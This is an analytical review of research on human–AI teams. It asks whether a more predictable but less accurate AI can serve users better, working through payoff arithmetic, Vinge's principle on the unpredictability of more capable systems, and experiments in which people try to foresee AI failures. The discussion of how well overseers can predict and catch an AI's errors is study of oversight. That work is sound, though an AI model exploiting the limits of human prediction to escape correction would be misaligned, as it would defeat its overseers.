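The system with random errors needs an accuracy *p* of 96% to earn the same amount, the solution to 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 3.2. If the 80% system's errors were random too, accepting everything would earn the user 0, so the whole 3.2 cents comes from knowing where it fails.

With a reward *r* for a right answer, a loss *L* for a wrong one and nothing for overriding, a system with accuracy *p* and random errors beats a system with accuracy *k* and known errors if

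(*p* − *k*) × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

The left side is the value of the extra right answers, and the right side is the cost of the wrong answers the user unknowingly accepts. For accuracies of 90% and 80%, both brackets equal 0.1, so the more accurate system is the better choice whenever a wrong answer costs less than a right one earns. In the table, the reward stays at 4 cents and the loss varies.

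| Loss for accepting a wrong answer | 80% accurate, errors known | 90% accurate, random errors | Accuracy at which random errors draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 3.2 | 3.4 | 87% |
| 4 cents | 3.2 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 8 cents | 3.2 | 2.8 | 93% |
| 16 cents | 3.2 | 2.0 | 96% |
| 36 cents | 3.2 | 0 | 98% |

The comparison also depends on what the user gains or loses by overriding the system. If the user can solve a task alone and come out 2 cents ahead, the system with known errors earns 3.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 cents, and the other system needs 98% accuracy to match it. If overriding is expensive, for example because it stops a production line, the other system can be the better choice. With a 16-cent loss for errors, the 90% system earns more once each override costs more than 6 cents.

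Few users know a system's errors perfectly. Suppose the user overrides a share *h* of the 80% system's wrong answers, but also a share *f* of its right ones. The earnings are then

3.2 × (1 − *f*) − 3.2 × (1 − *h*) = 3.2 × (*h* − *f*) cents

The difference *h* − *f* has to exceed 0.625 for the user to earn more than the 2.0 cents from the 90% system. A user who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly overrides 20% of the right answers has a difference of 0.6 and earns 1.92 cents, slightly less than someone who accepts every answer from the more accurate system. So users earn more with the less accurate system only if its errors follow a pattern that they have learned rather well.

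Users also need time to learn the pattern of a system's errors. If a user accepts everything for the first 30 rounds and then knows the pattern perfectly, the 80% system earns nothing on average during those rounds and 3.2 cents in each later one. Its total overtakes the 90% system's only after 80 rounds. A predictable but weaker system is therefore better suited to someone who will use it for months than to someone who will use it for an afternoon.

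None of this is a reason to prefer low accuracy. A system that was right 90% of the time and whose errors were known would earn 3.6 cents, more than either of the other systems.

### Why the most accurate classifier can lose

Bansal and colleagues generalized the argument by letting a classifier's confidence vary from case to case. In their model's standard settings, a mistake loses 1 point, the effort of redoing a case loses half a point, and the person never errs when working alone. The person therefore accepts a recommendation if the classifier's confidence is at least 75%. An accepted recommendation with a chance *q* of being right is worth 2*q* − 1 points on average, while a case that the person redoes is worth 0.5 points regardless of how good the classifier's advice was.

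Improving the classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't help the team if it stays below the threshold. For example, the team gains nothing when accuracy on a group of cases rises from 55% to 70%, because the person redoes those cases anyway, while a rise from 80% to 95% gains 0.3 points per case. Standard training rewards both improvements, so it can use a classifier's limited capacity on cases where the team doesn't benefit.

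In an example with 100 cases, one classifier is always right on 50 of them and right 70% of the time on the other 50. Its accuracy is 85%, and the team earns 50 + 25 = 75 points. A second classifier is just as good on the first 50, but is right 90% of the time on 20 of the others and only 50% of the time on the remaining 30. Its accuracy is lower, at 83%, but the team earns 50 + 16 + 15 = 81 points, because the person can accept its answers on 20 more cases.

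This conflict depends on the classifier being limited. If a classifier could report the true probability for every case, no other classifier with the same data could help the team more, at least if the person knows nothing else about the case. In the example, the second classifier helps the team more because the first can't be good on all 50 harder cases. Bansal and colleagues accept this condition. In their illustration, the classifier has to separate two classes with a straight line, and moving the line makes it more confident about one cluster of points but makes it misclassify another.

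Bansal and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial datasets and four real ones, using a simple linear classifier and a small neural network. Training directly for the team's payoff failed at first. A new classifier is unsure about nearly every case, and the payoff is the same for all cases below the threshold, so small adjustments didn't change the payoff and gave no indication of how to improve. They therefore started from the most accurate classifier and retrained it for the team's payoff. The table gives the linear classifier's average results before and after retraining, in points per case.

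| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Two moons (artificial) | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
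| Scenario1 (artificial) | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

Only Scenario1, which Bansal and colleagues built to resemble their illustration, improved on both payoffs. The figure of 0.500 for credit risk and reoffending is what a person earns by doing every case alone. Bansal and colleagues report that on credit risk, the retrained classifier had learned to be always uncertain. This in effect left every case to the person, although the original classifier had raised the actual payoff to 0.575.

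The way Bansal and colleagues calculate expected payoff probably explains much of the gap. Their formula credits each accepted case according to the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer. If there are two possible answers and the classifier states confidence *s* but is right with probability *q*, the average credit is (2*s* − 1)(2*q* − 1), while the person earns 2*q* − 1. A classifier that is right 90% of the time gets a credit of 0.64 if it states 90%, and 0.80 if it states 100%. The person accepts its answer and earns 0.80 in both cases. So the measure is not a proper scoring rule, as the Brier score is, and retraining can raise it just by making the classifier overstate its confidence. Bansal and colleagues attribute the gap to a general mismatch between training targets and evaluation measures. They ruled out poor optimisation by checking every linear classifier on simplified,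 two-feature versions of the data, where the gap remained.

That exhaustive search also gives the best estimate of how much there was to gain. Correct decisions are worth 1 point each. When the search maximized actual payoff, the payoff on new cases rose by 0.068 points on Scenario1 and 0.034 on two moons. On real data, it rose by only 0.005 for hospital deaths and 0.007 for reoffending, and it fell slightly on the two credit datasets because the search had fitted chance patterns in the training data.

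The neural network's result on Scenario1 shows another way an accurate system can fall short. The network was right on practically every case but earned only 0.854 points, because its stated confidence was often too low for the simulated user to accept its answers. Retraining raised the actual payoff to 0.911 but cut accuracy by ten percentage points. Keeping the same answers and raising the stated confidence would have earned nearly the full point. It therefore makes sense to check whether better confidence reports would be enough before giving up accuracy for the team's sake.

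### Predicting a better player

These calculations take a system's competence as given. Another argument, which goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is about how competence affects predictability. When Vinge proposed a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do.

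Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, developed the idea with examples from chess. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play the predicted move in any position and so play at least as well as Deep Blue. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all its moves. Anyone who writes a program that plays better than they do must therefore give up the ability to predict its exact moves.

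*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the same reasoning as a proof about superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. A person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

The argument that a person who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system depends on the person using only their own mind. Somebody with a second copy of a deterministic chess program can predict its every move, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because with the copy's help they can also play as well as the program. A reader of the Arbital entry objects that a person could do Deep Blue's calculations on paper, though the reader admits that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Arbital states the principle for prediction without machine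 aid, which answers the objection but narrows the conclusion. An overseer with a copy of the system, or with another capable program, may be able to predict much more than an unaided person could.

The argument also rules out only perfect prediction. Suppose a strong amateur could guess 90% of a chess program's moves. If the guesses were independent, the chance of getting 40 in a row right would be about 1.5%. The few wrong guesses might include the moves that decided the game, so the amateur could still lose every time. A large difference in skill is therefore compatible with high action predictability, and Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible.

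An agent's success can be predictable even when its individual actions are not. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak player can only guess each man's next move by looking for the best move they can find, so they would make the same guess for both. Yet they can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but can predict that they will arrive. The visitor only needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

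Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to separate predicting moves from predicting who wins. You write down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are identical for the two players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. Measuring how well you forecast individual moves therefore couldn't show which player will beat you. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that you missed something, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

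Unpredictable moves are not in themselves a sign of competence. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, writes that the more a superior opponent's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes of losing. A reader replies that against someone who plays completely at random, you also never know the next move, but you can be fairly sure of winning, and sillier surprises make you surer.

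A system also doesn't need intelligence to produce a predictable result through unpredictable steps. Another reader, responding to *Belief in Intelligence*, gives the example of a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Nobody can predict when the heating will switch on without knowing the weather or how many people will be in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict. The thermostat corrects for disturbances, which makes its steps vary and keeps the temperature steady. On this account, forcing the steps into a fixed pattern would make the result less predictable. A heater that ran from six to eight every morning would have perfect action predictability but would leave the room too hot on some days and too cold on others.

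The outcome is predictable only to someone who knows the goal. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver wants to go can't predict the destination, however skilled the driver is. Yampolskiy points out that the goals of real systems may be vague or only partly known. He adds that many routes to a desirable end are themselves undesirable. A driver might reach the airport by driving on the pavement, for example, so an overseer who is sure of the result may still have good reason to care about the steps.

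People can often predict more about an agent than its final results, even when they can't predict its exact moves. In *Vingean Agency*, Abram Demski describes a range of cases, from one where Alice knows everything Bob knows and more, and he can predict her only from her goals, to one where she is so simple that he can predict everything she does. Most cases fall in between. An example in the discussion below the post is a customer who expects a car mechanic to open the bonnet and pick up a wrench, but can't say which repair will follow. Alice can also become predictable without changing if Bob learns enough, as with the self-driving cars described earlier.

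Yampolskiy collects other examples of prediction at a coarser level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected economic rationality to make some behavior of superintelligent agents predictable, and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics exclude some possibilities. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these grids can't be forecast in detail without running them step by step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that reproduced the grids' large-scale behavior.

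The principle has exceptions in both directions. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a perfect noughts-and-crosses player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. People can play that game perfectly too, so a better player can't surprise them. He adds that a system less competent than people overall can still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

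The formal arguments support only a limited version of the claim that capability reduces predictability. In a complicated task, a forecaster without outside help can't predict every action of a system that performs better than they do. An organisation that insisted on predicting every action unaided would therefore have to use a system no better than its staff. Yampolskiy goes further and concludes that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible forever. But his proof covers only exact actions, and safety may depend on broader properties of a system's behaviour. For example, a programmer can guarantee that a chess program will make only legal moves, even though nobody can predict every move.

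### When an opponent can predict the system

Deep Blue's programmers wanted it to win and didn't need Kasparov to know its next move. Being predictable to an opponent can directly lower the score. In a penalty kick, for example, the kicker shoots left or right at the same moment as the goalkeeper dives. Suppose the kicker scores 90% of the time when the goalkeeper guesses wrong. When the goalkeeper guesses correctly, the kicker scores 60% of the time shooting right, the stronger side, and 30% shooting left.

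A kicker who always shoots right will soon face a goalkeeper who always dives right, and will score 60% of the time. Suppose instead that the kicker shoots left with probability *p*. The chance of scoring is then

0.9 − 0.6*p* if the goalkeeper dives left
0.6 + 0.3*p* if the goalkeeper dives right

These are equal when *p* is one third, and the kicker then scores 70% of the time whatever the goalkeeper does. That is ten percentage points more than the kicker would score by always shooting right. Game theorists call a random choice of this kind a mixed strategy. Choosing sides with a fair coin would be no better than always shooting right, because a goalkeeper who always dived left would limit the kicker to 60%.

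The earlier argument that randomness never helps fails here because the goalkeeper responds to what the kicker does. The kicker only has to keep each individual shot secret, and could publish the one-third rule and still score 70% of the time. Anyone could then forecast the kicker's success rate, but not the next shot.

Some contests don't reward randomness. In chess, both players see the whole board and take turns, so a player with a perfect strategy could publish it without doing any worse. But real programs make mistakes, and an opponent who can predict those mistakes can steer the game towards them.

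The same danger applies to known errors. The earlier system that is right 80% of the time earns its user 3.2 cents a round because the user knows where it fails. If it screens payments for fraud and criminals also know where it fails, they will send only cases that it gets wrong. The user then has to override every one of those and earns nothing. A 90% accurate system with random errors still earns 2.0 cents, because the criminals can't predict which cases it will get wrong. If criminals control a share *s* of the cases and the rest are ordinary, the system with known errors earns 3.2 × (1 − *s*) cents, which is less than the system with random errors earns once *s* exceeds 37.5%.

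A team would like its members, but not its opponents, to be able to predict the system. In the penalty kick, a private signal like the football players' code in Stefik's example would achieve this. Suppose a teammate who runs to the correct side can turn a third of the failed shots into goals. If the kicker always shoots right, the teammate knows where to run, and the pair score 60% + 13% = 73% of the time. If the kicker keeps to the one-third rule and secretly signals each choice, the pair score 70% + 10% = 80% of the time. The signal gives the teammate perfect action predictability and the goalkeeper none, so the pair can coordinate and still surprise the goalkeeper.

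The pair have to keep the signal secret from the goalkeeper. If the goalkeeper learns to read it and they don't notice, the kicker's own scoring rate drops to 50%, and the pair score only 67% of the time even with the teammate's help. They would have done better to shoot right openly every time.

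## Experiments in which people judge when an AI will be right

Predictable errors help a team of a person and an AI only if the person knows when to expect them. Since 2019, several research groups have tested whether people can learn where an AI fails, mostly with short games, quizzes and surveys. The results depend heavily on the pattern of the errors and on what people expect of an AI beforehand.

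### Predicting an AI pilot and a human pilot

Kandul and colleagues compared how well 119 students could predict an AI pilot and a human one. The game was lunar lander, in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to set it down between two flags before time runs out. Participants first played 30 rounds themselves. Only 10.5% of their attempts succeeded, and most participants never landed safely. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by the AI and 20 by a human, each stopped after 50% to 75% of the flight, and guessed whether the ship would land safely. Two guesses, picked at random at the end, each earned 8 Swiss francs if correct. Only some participants knew whether the AI or the human was flying.

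| Correct guesses | AI pilot | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, pilot's identity shown | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, pilot's identity shown | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, identity hidden | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed landings, identity hidden | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Both pilots succeeded on 60% of the recordings. Participants who knew who was flying were therefore right about 59% of the AI's landings and 68% of the human's. Always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time, which is about as accurate as participants were for the AI. This comparison is a little harsh, because participants got no feedback and so couldn't find out that most landings succeeded. They could also tell the AI's successes from its failures somewhat, predicting success for 62% of its successful landings and 46% of its failures, a difference of 16 percentage points. For the human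 pilot, the difference was 36 points.

A supervisor who took over whenever they expected the AI to fail would have interrupted 38% of the landings that were going to succeed and let 46% of the failures happen.

Participants believed that they had predicted both pilots equally well, though they had predicted the human more accurately. On average, their estimate of their own accuracy was close to the truth for the AI and slightly too low for the human, so they weren't overconfident in general. Better players were overconfident, however, since ten extra percentage points of success in the game went with about two points more confidence in their predictions but no more accuracy. Being good at a task may therefore do little to qualify someone to supervise an AI that does it differently.

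The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground to the landing pad, while people usually steadied the ship above the pad and then descended. Hiding the pilot's identity made no significant difference, so the gap was probably caused by the flying style rather than by prejudice about AI. But participants had spent 30 rounds trying to land the ship themselves, and they never learned whether their guesses about the AI were right, so the experiment measures how predictable the AI is at first sight. A supervisor who had watched a few hundred of its landings to the end might well have learned to recognize a successful slide.

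Kandul and colleagues deliberately held competence equal, so they found a difference in predictability but not a trade-off. The AI learned its flying style from training aimed only at successful landings. To test for a trade-off, researchers would have to train another AI to fly the way people do and check whether it failed more often than the first.

### Errors that people can learn

With feedback, people can learn an AI's errors quite well if the errors follow a simple rule. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check objects on an imaginary assembly line for defects, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. As in the earlier calculation, accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents. A random rule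 decided which objects were defective, so workers were not meant to learn to spot defects themselves. They could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

One worker's log shows how she learned when to override Marvin, which was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its verdicts on small blue ones and lost money on those. She learned to override the blue ones too, then made another mistake on a red one, and only after that seems to have realised that the colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

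Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game and varied the pattern of Marvin's errors.

| Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|
| Marvin errs on two kinds of object (red squares and small circles) instead of one | Workers earned less |
| Each object has more visible features | Workers generally earned less |
| A single kind of object takes more features to describe | Workers earned more |
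| Marvin errs on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the rule, and on no others | Workers still improved with practice, but found it harder to trust Marvin |
| Marvin errs on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and on 15% of all others | The share of workers making the best choice stayed near 50% |

Bansal and colleagues attribute the result in the third row to the errors being more specific. The result may look odd, since a longer description should be harder to learn. Patterns were hard when people had to remember two separate exceptions, or when many features might have mattered.

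The result in the last row could be due to the payoffs rather than to people's inability to cope with random errors. If Marvin is wrong about 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting his verdict on one of them earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. A worker who had learned the rule perfectly would still have gained very little by acting on it, and anyone who particularly disliked losing 16 cents might sensibly have overridden every verdict. The experiment can't distinguish workers who failed to learn the pattern from workers who decided that acting on it wasn't worth the risk.

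Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, to remove people who weren't trying. This left about 19 workers in each version. But some of the people removed may have tried and failed to find the rule, in which case Marvin's errors were harder to learn than the results suggest.

Bansal and colleagues' main conclusion is that systems with the same accuracy can produce different team results, depending on how easy their errors are to learn. They also advise developers that a negligible loss of accuracy is often worth accepting to make errors easier to learn. The experiment didn't test this advice, because no group worked with a less accurate but more predictable Marvin. The advice follows from the arithmetic in the previous section if users learn the errors well enough, and the game suggests that they can when the rule is short and the relevant features are easy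 to see.

People often can't see the features they would need to predict an AI's errors. Bansal and colleagues point out that an AI and its user may have different information. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take their medication, which isn't in the records, while a program may use trends in the records that the doctor hasn't looked at. If the program always fails for the same reason but the doctor can't see that reason, its errors will seem random.

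### The same kind of rule in a more complicated game

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a study using the video game StarCraft II, suggests how much the plain view matters. The work was part of a programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Participants, who had each played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, defended a base with two groups of five soldiers against waves of three enemies. In each wave they could control both groups or hand one to an AI. The researchers had sabotaged the AI so that it did badly in about a third of the waves. In one version, it stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

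That rule combines two conditions, as Marvin's trouble with small circles does. Yet Druce and colleagues found no evidence that participants' mental models or results improved significantly without help. A StarCraft player sees positions, health and numbers change constantly, and nothing on the screen indicates that an odd number of soldiers matters. Some participants decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible and hardly wanted to use it again. Others explained its behavior in human terms, such as saying it was scared of the big enemies.

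Participants got better at choosing when to use the AI after working through explanations of its actions in recorded games. Some also lured enemies out of the bottom left of the map so that the AI wouldn't fail.

Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a complex, more capable one. Their study did not test this, because it compared play with and without explanations rather than a weak AI with a strong one. If anything, their result supports keeping the more capable AI and explaining its failures. But these failures were unusually easy to explain, because the researchers had introduced them deliberately and each followed a definite rule.

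An agent they trained for the arcade game Amidar was a harder case. It played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but their software could not produce a sensible explanation of its moves. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. Someone who had watched it play a hundred ordinary games could have predicted its usual score well, but would have had no warning that its score would collapse when the board changed.

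Knowing how a system works doesn't necessarily help either. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an AI writing assistant, and gave half of them a description of its inner workings. The researchers expected this group to steer the assistant more deliberately and leave fewer errors in their letters. The group understood the assistant better but left more errors. The StarCraft II explanations, by contrast, described particular situations in which the AI did well or badly, which is much closer to what a user needs to catch a mistake.

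### What a short game can and can't show

All these tasks are artificial, and the participants were new to them, which could make them worse or better than real users at judging when an AI will be right. Employees who use a system for months see many more of its errors than a Mechanical Turk worker who plays one game. But Marvin's users learned at once whether each verdict was right, while a doctor may not find out for months, or ever, that a program's advice was wrong. Players of a game also know the exact penalty for a mistake.

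Short games are therefore better for comparing patterns of error than for estimating how well people will do at work. Workers with instant feedback and three visible features struggle more with two exceptions than with one, so a busy nurse probably wouldn't find two easier. But nobody can tell from Marvin how many weeks the nurse would need to learn them, or whether the hospital would update the program before then.

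The games also leave out expertise. Marvin's users had no opinion about whether an object was defective, so they judged Marvin only by its record. An experienced doctor can also judge the advice itself, and may notice that it is absurd without knowing when the program tends to fail. The experiments may therefore underestimate how many errors an expert would catch. But experts may also trust a program too little when it is right and they are wrong, a mistake Marvin's users could not make.

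### What people expect of an AI

People already have expectations of a new system before they see how it performs. In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, one group never learned the true scores, so their answers show what they assumed. They expected another person to get 0.8 more questions right out of 12 than they did themselves, and an AI to get 3.0 more. The groups that saw the scores lowered their estimates, but not far enough. After 16 sets of questions, they still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than a person with nearly the same scores.

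Participants also expected an AI to be about equally good at everything, though they thought a person might know a lot about art and little about video games. They assumed that an AI's results on the four topics would rise and fall together. When the less accurate AI did worse overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for every topic, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. Four rounds on each topic were not enough for them to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses properly.

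Kelly and colleagues wanted the AI to match the human players' accuracy on each topic, so they picked whichever language model came close on that topic. The "AI" that participants judged could therefore be several models combined to have a human player's strengths. The experiment shows that people are slow to stop assuming that an AI is equally capable across topics, but it doesn't show that this assumption is wrong about any single real system.

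People may also assume that an AI will choose what a person would choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked participants to predict the choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on behalf of a user in a series of decision problems. On a scale from 0 (the average human choice) to 1 (the model's actual choice), the average prediction was substantially closer to 0. This concerns action predictability, while Kelly and colleagues measured expected scores. The two results are compatible, because a person can expect an AI to know far more than they do and still expect it to make the choices a person would make.

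Researchers know that people tend to put themselves in the system's place, and try to guard against it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants guess a language model's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. The instructions stress that they should guess what the model will answer, even if they think that answer is wrong or unreasonable.

### Generalizing from one answer to another

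Nobody can test a language model on every question before using it, so people try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function, and give an example of how it can make a more capable model worse to use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may assume that it can do all mathematics, and then trust its wrong answers on single-variable problems.

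Suppose the user has one question of each kind. With the weaker model, they ask only the arithmetic question and get one right answer. With the stronger model, they ask all three and get two right answers and one wrong one. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *β* points, the user earns 1 point with the weaker model and 2 − *β* with the stronger. The stronger model is the worse choice only if a wrong answer loses more points than a right one earns.

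To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 standard test tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision. A program trained on the judgements could predict moderately well which pairs would lead to one. It predicted that people were more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%).

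Vafa and colleagues then used the program in place of people to estimate what users would believe about eight real language models. They scored the beliefs with this formula:

score = average of [*y* × *b* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)] ÷ average of [*y* + *α*(1 − *y*)]

*y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the user's estimated belief that it will, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. Setting *α* = 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever they think it is at least 50% likely to be right, and *α* = 99 suits one who requires 99%. The table gives the scores of four of the models, from weaker to stronger. Higher scores are better.

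| Model | 50% required | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% level and the worst at the 99% level. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and can do worse than smaller ones where mistakes have serious consequences.

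The score does not fully support the second part of that conclusion. When *α* is 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong (96% for a model that errs on a fifth of the questions). The score is then close to people's average doubt about the model's wrong answers, and because of the division, the number of wrong answers hardly affects it. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that users would give its wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, compared with 61% for Alpaca's.

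Suppose users accept wrong answers at those rates, and a weak model gets 60 out of 100 questions wrong while a strong one gets 20 wrong. Users would accept about 37 wrong answers from the weak model and 12 from the strong one, so the strong model would do far less damage despite its worse score.

Even the extra confidence may be partly a result of accuracy. The program estimates a user's belief from the text of the two questions and from whether the model got the first one right. A stronger model gets more first questions right, which makes users more confident that it will get the next one right, whether or not it can. Users would therefore tend to doubt its wrong answers less, even if its failures were no stranger than a weak model's. The differences are also small, and Vafa and colleagues calculated them from only 500 sampled question pairs, although the scores fall fairly steadily as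 the models get stronger.

Some of the individual failures are hard to foresee. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 correctly answered a question about consumer spending and then got a basic sum wrong. It kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle but not in an almost identical one. All eight models are now old, and newer ones rarely make such mistakes. The same method could still show whether people are any better at guessing where today's models fail.

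Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that participants saw only one answer before revising their estimate, and that people's expectations may change as they get used to language models. Their results support the claim that people misjudge a capable model after very little contact with it, but are weak evidence that people would be better off with a less capable one.

### Reactions to errors on easy tasks

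Failures like Llama-2's wrong sum surprise people because people find such tasks easy. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found in laboratory experiments that people apply human ideas of difficulty to AI. They treat a failure on a task that people find easy as strong evidence that the AI is bad in general, and a success on a hard one as strong evidence that it is good. Since an AI can fail at something easy and still be good at most things, these judgments can lead people to reject a useful system or adopt a poor one.

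A newer experiment found a smaller effect on what people do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the diagram correctly. The rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

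As expected, more errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams (23 cents on average) and people who had seen it fail on complex ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had predicted a larger gap because they thought errors on easy tasks would make the tool seem less predictable and so less attractive.

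The bids were also less sensitive to errors than one might expect. Someone who expected the same error rate as in the demonstration would value the chance at 45 cents after one error in ten and at 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the description for the tool themselves, so doubts about their own descriptions may have kept their bids low even when the tool had done well.

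An average bid can also hide what people learned. A participant who saw the tool fail on the five simplest diagrams and worked out the pattern should bid almost nothing for a simple diagram and nearly 50 cents for a complex one. A participant who saw the opposite pattern should do the reverse. Over a balanced set of diagrams, both would bid about 25 cents on average. The averages would therefore be equal whether everyone had learned the pattern perfectly or nobody had noticed it. Separate bids for simple and complex diagrams would distinguish these cases.

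Errors on easy tasks may still affect what people believe, since they lowered participants' questionnaire ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than errors on hard tasks did. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams did reduce bids more than five errors on hard ones, but this comparison was exploratory and needs repeating. The experiment also showed everyone a summary of how often the tool had failed, which made the kind of misjudgement Dreyfuss and Raux describe less likely.

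Anthis and colleagues now think it matters both whether a system's strengths match what people expected and how clearly people can see those strengths. A pocket calculator is far better than a person at arithmetic and can do little else, but everyone knows what it can do and readily relies on it. In their experiment, both patterns of error were about equally easy to notice. They propose a follow-up in which the errors are random or depend on something people would overlook, such as an unusual character in a label, and they expect this to put people off more.

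Such a follow-up would test the value of predictability much more directly, because it would vary how learnable the errors are while keeping their number the same. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also points out that researchers have rarely compared different patterns of AI error this way. Marvin's assembly line remains one of the few direct comparisons, and it used a much simpler AI than those people now work with.

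### An adviser that switches between two models

If people lose trust in an AI that surprises them, a designer could make it agree with them more often. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) propose doing this only where the user is confident. They train one model to give the answer a confident person would give, and another to be right where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident.

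The proposal assumes that people keep their own answer when they are confident, and that when they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident. For example, suppose that on the cases a person is unsure about, the person is right 50% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI disagrees with the person on 30% of the cases they are confident about, the person follows it on 70% of the unsure cases and is right on 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of the unsure cases overall. If the AI always agreed with them when they were confident, they would always follow it when unsure and be right on 80% of those cases.

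Amin and colleagues prove that, for a single model, agreeing with the person can conflict with being right where the person is unsure. If the two aims require opposite changes to the model's settings, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy on the unsure cases by more as the model approaches the greatest agreement it can reach. The conflict arises only if the model is too limited to treat those cases differently from the rest. The switching system, which is a single adviser from the user's point of view, achieves both aims, so a large enough model might too.

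They tested the idea on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five breeds of dog, which people often confuse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. People working alone answered 65.1% correctly.

| Type of AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Trained to agree with confident people | 61.7 | 60.7 |
| Trained for cases where people are unsure | 61.0 | 70.0 |
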